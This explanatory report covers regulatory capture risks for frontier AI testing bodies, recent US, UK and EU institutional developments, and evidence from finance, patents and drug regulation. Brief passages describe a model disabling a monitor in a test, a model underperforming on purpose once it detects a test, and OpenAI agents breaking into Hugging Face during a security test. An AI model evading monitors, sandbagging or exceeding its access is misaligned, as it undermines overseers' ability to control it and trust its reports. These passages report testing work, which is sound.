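# Safeguards against capture in frontier AI testing bodies: independent leadership, reviewable methods, appeals and representation

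## Who tests frontier AI models now, and what bodies are proposed

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A testing body is a public or private organisation that tests such models for dangerous capabilities or sets the rules for the tests, ideally before the developers (the companies or groups that trained the models) release them. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each set up a government office for this kind of work in 2023 or 2024, and during 2026 three of the largest developers began planning a body of their own. Any such body can be captured, meaning that a particular interest, whether the companies being tested or the government of the day, steadily shifts the body's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. Regulators of brokers, drugs and aircraft have long faced this problem, and their safeguards are the obvious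 place to look for ones that might suit AI.

### Which models count

Rules need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and lawmakers have mostly set it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, prefers benchmark scores, with thresholds that the testing body would choose and keep updating.

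A compute threshold is fairly easy to check, but it becomes outdated as training gets more efficient and smaller runs reach the same abilities. Benchmark scores track ability more directly, but whoever picks the benchmarks helps decide which companies face testing at all, so the definition itself is an attractive target for capture.

### What a test involves

Before a model is released, testers mostly look for three dangers, including cyber and biological risks. For cyber risk, they put the model in an isolated computer network, give it tools and a goal such as reaching a protected server, and record how far it gets without help. For biological risk, they test whether the model could give someone with little training the practical help needed to make a pathogen. Specialists write laboratory questions that textbooks don't answer, or compare novices using the model with novices using only a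 search engine.

Loss of control is harder to define. It means a model acting against its developer's intentions in ways people cannot easily correct. Hassabis proposes testing for attempts to bypass safety guardrails and for signs of deception. For example, a tester might set a task the model can finish only by switching off a monitor, then check whether it does so and what it reports afterwards.

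A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have written poor prompts or allowed too few attempts, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed as a result. Failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability unless the testers could try hard to elicit it, and most of what they need to do that belongs to the developer.

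Testers need access to the model, and the level of access can vary. The public interface provides the model with all its refusals and filters in place. To learn what a determined user or someone who stole the model could get out of it, testers need a version without those safeguards, and preferably a view of its intermediate reasoning and permission to train it further. They also need a lot of computing power, because a model working as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools, can run for hours, and a single attempt proves little. Hassabis expects the computing and specialist staff to require substantial funding, probably mostly from industry.

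Testers also need the developer's confidential test results, its account of its safeguards and its incident records. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether the version under test is the one that will be released, or whether the developer's staff noticed a problem months earlier. If a tester has no legal right to these documents, the developer decides what to share and when.

### The public bodies

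The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, so it began with no power to demand access to a model or block its release. Developers have given it access by agreement. It is a testing and research office inside government, and its leaders can hold other government posts. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

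Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration started it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It too began without its own statute and has tested models under agreements with their developers. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, reported in July that one director had resigned after three months.

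The European Commission's AI Office stands on much firmer legal ground. The AI Act puts the Commission in charge of supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission does that work through the Office, which is one of its own departments and not a separate agency. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They run in steps:

- The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information (Article 91).
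- If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or by further technical means, including source code (Article 92).
- It can call on the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
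- It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

Even so, the Act does not require a developer to get the Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and the Commission acts mainly on what it learns from documents, complaints and warnings. But developers cannot decline to cooperate, as they can in the UK and the US.

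### The American voluntary review

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, published by Lawfare (October 2026), describes the voluntary framework the order set up, under which the government can have access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so on paper a developer may release its model without the review.

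The same article explains why few people believe the review is really voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The department, which oversees CAISI, can evidently stop a release even if CAISI cannot. The terms of the review are also hard for outsiders to examine, because officials would not disclose how the framework operates, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

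### From a federal regulator to a private authority, June to September 2026

Companies published designs while the government improvised, including a blueprint that OpenAI released on 2 June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists among its proposals a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would adopt the substance of recent state laws, including SB 53, and then override the states.

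Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared these plans with the one that Hassabis published on 14 July and found that all three men agreed on outside testing before release. They disagreed about whether the government should have the final say.

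Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded regulator of US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, usually under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The appeal for AI is that an industry can pay for staff and computing power that a civil service budget may not cover. Government supervision matters just as much, because without it nobody outside the industry can overrule members who write rules to suit themselves. Hassabis's proposal included federal oversight, with reviews that would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model in the US.

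Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, and within days the administration was considering something similar. The Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, describes an independent regulator that would vet the safety of models with industry input. A Chinese news flash on the same story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, adds that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to shape the plan, that the new body would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Technology leaders had been complaining that the summer's interventions were arbitrary, and the proposal for a standing body with known procedures was partly a response to those complaints.

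By August a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation was circulating inside the administration. It went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Two later accounts, both drawing on The Information's reporting, give different but compatible reasons. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a lack of support within the administration. 李 (2026), in a fuller Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. 李 also reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

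Events also added to the pressure for a joint body. During a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that private talks about a joint body were already under way by then, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

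On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing, incident reporting and outside auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Four days later, Stan noted that its enforcement powers remained undefined.

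Nobody had the top job at that point. According to 李, the people under discussion for its leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. The organisers had not formally approached everyone on the list. They had reportedly sounded out Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI policy until June, and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z.

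On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a government document that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". They promised internal controls over their models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. The accord did not create a regulator. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Standards Authority is also planned to certify auditors, so three of the signatories could end up deciding who is fit to audit them.

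### Who controls the tester?

Over about four months, the leading American plan had changed from a federal agency that could keep a model out of use, to a private body under federal supervision, and then to a private body with no supervision. Critics objected to both ends of this range. In the Fortune article *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing and against a regulator that the White House controls. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

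Both worries, capture by the government and capture by the industry, can apply to the same body. CAISI, for example, has depended on the administration for its director and on developers for access to models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate".

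Much therefore depends on details that a press announcement can leave out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* similarly predicts that the success of a FINRA-style body will depend on early design choices. Five of those choices bear directly on capture. The body can have independent leadership, which neither the companies nor a minister can pick and dismiss at will. Its funding can come at arm's length, so that no developer pays its own tester. Its methods can be reviewable, so that outsiders can check how it reached a result without revealing the secret test questions. Developers can have a way to appeal rulings they think are wrong, as can members of the public who think a ruling is too lenient. Academics, civil society groups and smaller developers can hold voting seats where the body makes its rules.

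## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define a regulator as captured when an industry has deliberately and repeatedly pushed regulation away from the public interest. People often use the term more loosely, for a regulator whose decisions happen to please an industry. Under the stricter definition, a single bad decision does not count as capture, nor does a policy that helps the industry by accident. The captor is usually an industry, but Carpenter and Moss accept that a labour union or another organised interest can also capture a regulator.

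Regulatory capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, the public still gains from regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or entirely replaced the regulator.

Capture can tighten rules or weaken them. A captured testing body might demand tests so expensive that only the largest developers could afford them, which would keep rivals out. Or it might run weak tests that every developer passes. Carpenter and Moss call this weakening of the rules corrosive capture, and note that much of the recent debate about captured regulators concerns it.

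### Why regulators give way

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He started from the fact that only the state can lawfully force people to do things, which makes its power worth acquiring. An industry could ask the state for cash, but new firms would soon enter the market to share it, so control over who may enter is usually worth more. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

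Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little, and following every regulatory decision would take more time and effort than the savings are worth. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise much more easily, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021). The US quotas on imported oil cost the public $5 billion a year or more, and Stigler was sure that informed voters would have rejected them in a direct vote, but voters don't get to decide on individual quotas.

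In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added unequal information to the theory of capture, using a model with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its true costs, but the legislature does not. The agency sometimes learns them, and the firm then profits if the agency keeps quiet. The firm therefore has a reason to reward silence, perhaps with the promise of a job. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reports, or by reducing the profit the firm makes from secrecy. In AI testing, the secret might be a dangerous ability that only the developer and the tester know about.

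Interest groups can also capture a regulator by overloading it with information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described as "information capture" in 2010. US administrative law obliges agencies to consider every submission, so these groups can flood them with complex material to get the outcome they want (Kwak 2014, *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*). Critics with smaller budgets then struggle to follow the argument, let alone answer it.

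In what Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that what suits the industry also suits the public. This can happen without bribes or masses of paperwork. According to ProMarket's summary of Kwak's theory, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. An AI tester who used to work with a developer's safety staff, admires their research and often meets them at conferences is open to all three influences.

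### How to prove it

Carpenter and Moss ask for three things from anyone who claims that capture has occurred:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show that it is wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

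People who allege capture very often leave out the third requirement. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider the closest to a proven American example, does not fully meet it.

As a shortcut, Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained from it. In one test, he compared American states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where trucks competed less with trains because railway journeys were long. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states.

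The pattern is consistent with railways lobbying for tight weight limits wherever trucks threatened them. Their involvement was obvious in Texas and Louisiana, because a truck serving two or more railway stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, half the limit for a truck serving one. In other states, the correlation alone doesn't show whether railways influenced the limits.

Almost any rule, including a good one, makes somebody better off, so finding a winner does not by itself show capture. The economist Sam Peltzman points out in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones. The public may still gain from that requirement.

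Capture is hard to prove even after a disaster. Kwak's chapter opens with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

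This looks like capture, and it was one of many decisions that favoured banks in the years before the 2008 crisis. But an honest official could have believed that freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak accepts that bad outcomes don't prove bad policy, and that it is hard to show that financial deregulation as a whole went against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time. Some decisions are harder to excuse, such as when the Office of Thrift Supervision let the bank IndyMac backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was.

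The same criterion can separate capture from its lookalikes in AI. Suppose developers complain about a test for biological risk and the testing body drops it. If the body's own scientists had independently concluded that the test measured nothing useful, this is honest agreement, and the public has lost nothing. If the body employed no biologist and took the developers' word for it, whether this is capture depends on what the developers knew. Sound advice harms nobody, and bad advice given in good faith is a mistake rather than capture. Advice the developers knew to be misleading would count towards capture, even if every official acted honestly.

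A tight budget might explain the decision just as well, because good biological tests are expensive. That would be underfunding rather than capture, unless the developers had lobbied to keep the body's budget small. Or the staff may have misread their data. Such errors should hurt developers about as often as they help them, so a long run of errors in the developers' favour is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove intent.

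Carpenter and Moss admit that such a demanding test will miss some real capture. They prefer that to finding capture where there is none, which they think is a far more common mistake. People who design a new testing body have an easier task, because they only need to know whether the risk of capture is large enough to justify safeguards, not prove that capture has happened.

### Is an AI testing body unusually exposed?

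The argument that it is has four premises:

- A few companies hold most of the expertise.
- Those companies decide how much access testers get.
- Testers and developers hire from the same small pool of people.
- The public cannot check the results.

If all this is true, a developer can sway a testing body's judgement more easily than most companies can sway their regulator's, and with less risk of being noticed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on work by Thomas Metcalf to make a related argument about technology in general, linking capture to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the firms they oversee.

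The premise about expertise is only partly right. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, some among the best in the field. Its US counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) opposes a central government regulator but accepts that both institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people.

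Governments can evidently recruit good testers if they spend enough, although a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila points out that private-sector pay makes this difficult. But hiring cannot give them knowledge of a particular model, such as how the developer trained it and what it did in internal tests.

Testing bodies in the UK and the US depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, but those in the EU do not. A developer unhappy with one British or American report could give testers less access the next time, and testers can anticipate this without being threatened. Legislators can close this gap in the law.

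Testing bodies have a small pool of qualified staff to draw on. Hiring from developers brings in expertise but adds to the risk of capture, because the new staff have old colleagues, and perhaps future employers, at the companies they test. One expert whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, arguing that few credible leaders in AI policy were both independent of the industry and unlikely to seek a job in it after government. Two other experts did not think that movement between government and industry was a major issue at the time.

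The public can check more of a testing body's work than the argument assumes. Once a model is released, independent researchers can probe it through the public interface, and anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. If a testing body passed a model that readily helped people commit cyberattacks, somebody would probably find out. But outsiders would struggle to check results for a version without safeguards, or for a model that the developer uses only internally. A body that overlooked a rare, catastrophic danger could also look competent for years. The premise that the public can check little therefore mostly holds for the risks that matter most.

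The risk of capture is therefore greatest for a body with little money, no legal right of access and no duty to publish. A well-funded body with both that right and that duty would still face the staffing problem, but its risk would not obviously be higher than a bank regulator's.

Ball doubts that developers are the main concern. One objection is that technology companies have very seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. Other evidence supports this. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, and one interviewee thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a Washington Examiner columnist recalls asking who was lobbying for lighter rules and always being told it was the largest firms.

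This is a good reply to Stigler, who expected industries to seek control over who could enter their markets. It barely addresses corrosive capture, because companies that lobby for lighter rules are the ones likely to want a lenient tester. Ball was also writing in April 2025, before the three leading American laboratories began designing their own standards body and a competitor called them a "cartel".

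Ball also objects that many interests besides the AI industry would try to sway a central regulator. Lawyers, teachers, doctors, banks and media companies could lose business to AI, and might press for rules that slow its development or require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with licensed work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open, and fears a central regulator would let them avoid doing so.

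Carpenter and Moss's definition easily covers this sort of capture. How serious it is depends on the body's powers. A lawyers' association would gain little from capturing an office that tests only for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. If the office could also decide how people may use a model, or delay a release indefinitely, many more groups would want to influence it.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that advocacy groups warning about harm can persuade officials that controls are necessary, and that industry lobbyists then shape the details in their own favour. Keeping developers at a distance is therefore not enough to prevent capture.

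### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues carried out their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. No government in the US, the UK or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the results are now a historical record. The interviewees were mostly American researchers, think-tank staff and advocates, along with a current and a former congressional staffer and four experts from EU or UK organisations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which companies can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

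| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy (lobbying, private meetings and events) | 13 |
| Academic capture (shaping research through funding and computing power) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones) | 9 |
| Status (officials' deference to technical experts and prominent executives) | 7 |
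| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Five more channels, including the revolving door and the capture of private auditors, each came up in three to six interviews. Only one expert raised Wagner's flood of paper, perhaps because there were so few formal rules to comment on. That expert mentioned the many industry submissions on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework.

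Agenda-setting is the kind of influence most directly relevant to testing. One interviewee complained that companies promote misleading proxies for the harm in question. Another said that companies like to fight over technical details, where officials have to argue on the companies' terms and with the companies' numbers. A testing body's work is almost entirely technical. If developers can persuade it that a convenient benchmark measures danger, they don't need to lobby over individual results.

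Most of the interviewees nonetheless did not think that US AI policy was captured. Asked what regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals, which makes it hard to say what would count as a shift away from the public interest. Preventing harm was the only goal with broad agreement, with support in 15 interviews. Capture should therefore be easier to recognise in a body whose only job is to find dangerous capabilities than in a general AI regulator.

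The team chose its interviewees for their expertise and availability, not at random, and the list of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The counts show what informed outsiders were worried about in early 2024. They don't measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in news about AI regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss the reports. From those discussions and earlier research, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

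The team then applied the list to 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Influence over public debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Almost half of the articles also contained a story that served to justify the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is needless red tape (15).

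These numbers cover much more than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The list includes hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and ignoring existing laws. A company can break copyright law without distorting a regulator's decisions. The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters stories.

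Even trained readers found the mechanisms hard to identify. Before discussion, the two labellers agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. It is useful as a catalogue of tactics to watch for.

Neither study can show that a company's influence changed a particular decision for the worse, and neither examined a testing body at work. To show such influence at a testing body, researchers would need its draft reports, the developers' comments on them and the final versions. They could then see whether the changes repeatedly favoured developers without a good scientific reason, and whether the developers had knowingly pushed for them.

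## Independence from developers and from the government

Independence can belong to a person or to an office. A person is independent if they have no personal reason to favour one side, such as a past job, shares, a spouse's career or a post they hope to get. An office is independent if its holder can displease powerful people and stay in the job. That depends on who appoints the holder, for how long, and who can dismiss them and on what grounds.

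A testing body can be independent of the government without being independent of developers, and vice versa. William Humphrey joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, in 1925. The president could remove him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch writes that Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party, perhaps along with close links to lumber interests that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Conversely, a testing body could be led by a scrupulous scientist who owns no shares but whom a minister can dismiss at will.

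Rules about the people who lead a testing body mostly protect it from developers, while rules about the office, such as who can hire and fire its leaders, mostly protect it from the government. In a private body founded by developers, the companies might hire and fire the leaders, so rules about the office would also protect it from developers.

### Rules about people

The mildest safeguard is disclosure. Board members and staff list their shares, past employers, research grants and close relatives' jobs, ideally in a public register. Disclosure doesn't remove conflicts of interest, but the stricter safeguards depend on it, because nobody can ask a tester to step aside over a tie they don't know about.

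Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision. A tester who recently left Anthropic would test other companies' models but not Anthropic's. Existing US ethics rules for federal staff are similar. For a year after leaving an employer, officials should normally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, though their agency can let them take part.

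Recusal works better for conflicts from past jobs than for conflicts from shareholdings. Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, so a delay to one company's model benefits its rivals' shareholders. A tester who held Anthropic shares and was recused from Anthropic's tests would still have a financial reason to be hard on OpenAI and Google. The remedy is divestment, or selling the shares before taking the job. That can be expensive for someone whose pay came mostly in stock, and shares in an unlisted company may be hard to sell at all. US tax law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax on sales that ethics rules force on them, but a private testing body could not offer its recruits the same benefit.

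A cooling-off period is a set time during which a former official may not work for a company they regulated, or a new official may not rule on their old employer. In practice, the restrictions are often narrower. A former SEC enforcement chief who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis could not personally appear before the SEC for a year, according to *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* by the watchdog group POGO. He could still advise his colleagues and their clients behind the scenes. POGO also counted 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff declared that they intended to represent companies before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving, according to an article from the business school Chicago Booth.

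Banning former testers from appearing before their old testing body would do little for AI testing. Their most valuable knowledge is what the tests contain and what the testers look for, and a developer that hires them can use it even if they never speak to their old colleagues. The ban would have to cover work such as preparing models for the tests they used to run.

A board can also limit the damage from any one member's ties by giving most of its seats to public members, who have no material tie to the regulated industry. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones. Much depends on how the rules define a tie. If they ignore any job that ended more than two years ago, a developer's former head of policy could soon fill a public seat. A public majority is also of little use if its members must rely on their industry colleagues to explain the tests.

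### What the revolving door does to regulators

The revolving door between regulators and industry may lead officials to go easy on future employers. It may also lead ambitious officials to be tough in order to show off their skill. Researchers have found evidence of both.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. They were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them. These patents were broader than others and were cited less by later patents, a common sign of low quality.

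The examiners seem to have been lenient because they had jobs in mind. Their leniency was strongest in years when firms were actively hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, which is otherwise hard to explain. If examiners had simply joined firms whose inventions they admired, the patents they granted those firms should have been better than average, but they were worse.

At the SEC, by contrast, the prospect of a private job seems to have gone with tougher enforcement overall. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They compared each lawyer's later career with three measures of how tough the outcome was, such as whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. But they also found some signs of lawyers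 currying favour.

This result is weaker than the patent one. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, objects to how the team measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of their work, and thinks the limitations are too great for meaningful conclusions. An investigator at POGO told The New York Times that the study covered only cases that reached litigation, whereas the group had found contact between current and former staff long before that stage. The data therefore omit any case that a former colleague talked the SEC out of bringing. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive and focused on the senior people who run its divisions. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they think these appointments can bring an industry's outlook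 into the agency, which is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture.

The best evidence on existing financial ties, as opposed to the hope of a future job, comes from the committees of outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve medicines. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, comparing members with and without financial ties to the company whose drug was under discussion.

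| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to a member with no ties |
|---|---|
| To the drug's maker only | 1.49 times |
| To the drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 times (not statistically significant) |
| A seat on an advisory board for the drug's maker only | 4.97 times |

If a member with no ties had an even chance of voting for the drug, a member with a tie only to its maker would have about a 60% chance, and one on the maker's advisory board about 83%. Some of this difference may be selection, because companies presumably invite experts who already like their products. But the reason an adviser leans towards one developer matters little to a testing body.

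The contrast between patents and securities cases probably arises because outsiders see more of an SEC lawyer's work than a patent examiner's. SEC lawyers face opponents in public, where law firms that might hire them can judge their skill. Patent examiners decide many routine applications, and hardly anyone notices one generous decision. AI testing has elements of both. A tester who finds a spectacular way around a model's safeguards becomes more employable, so ambition probably encourages thorough testing there. But outsiders don't learn when a tester stops after three attempts or describes a worrying result as inconclusive. If this explanation is right, the revolving door is most dangerous in the unpublished parts of the work.

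### How KPMG got the inspection lists

A departing tester could do the most harm by taking the tests along. Something very similar has happened in auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It examines only some of a firm's audits each year and keeps its choices secret until shortly before the inspection, so the firm has a reason to do every audit properly.

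KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been getting poor inspection results. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. A second PCAOB employee passed on information while seeking a job at KPMG, then joined the firm. A third, who was also looking for a job at KPMG, stayed at the PCAOB and supplied information about the 2016 and 2017 inspections. In 2016, senior KPMG staff used a leaked list to re-review audits they knew would be inspected.

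The scheme ended in early 2017, after someone at KPMG reported it internally and the firm informed the regulators. The PCAOB had not detected it. KPMG dismissed several people. In 2019 it admitted the facts in an SEC order and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

AI test questions would be worth even more to a developer than this list was to KPMG, because the list helped only with the audits on it. A developer with the questions could train its model to respond harmlessly to them, and outsiders would need new questions to distinguish the better score from a real improvement in safety.

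Job hunting played a part throughout, so the rules need to apply before testers resign. The body could require testers to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and remove their access to secret material the same day. It could also divide the questions so that few people see the full set, and log who opens which questions. Each cooling-off period could bar former staff from a developer's evaluation work until the body had replaced the questions they had seen. For most testers that might take months, which is easier to enforce and defend than a ban of several years from the whole industry.

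### Rules about the office

A fixed term, such as the seven years FTC commissioners serve, lets officials outlast the politician who appointed them. If the terms on a board end at different times, no single government can easily replace everyone at once, and if terms are non-renewable, members do not have to please whoever decides on reappointments. But officials may not serve their full term if they can be dismissed at any time. The usual remedy is to allow removal only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct, and not for disagreement over policy.

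In the United States, leaders of independent agencies have mostly lost their legal protection against dismissal without cause. That protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the executor, reasoning that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts and had no share of the president's executive power. Over the following decades, Congress created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

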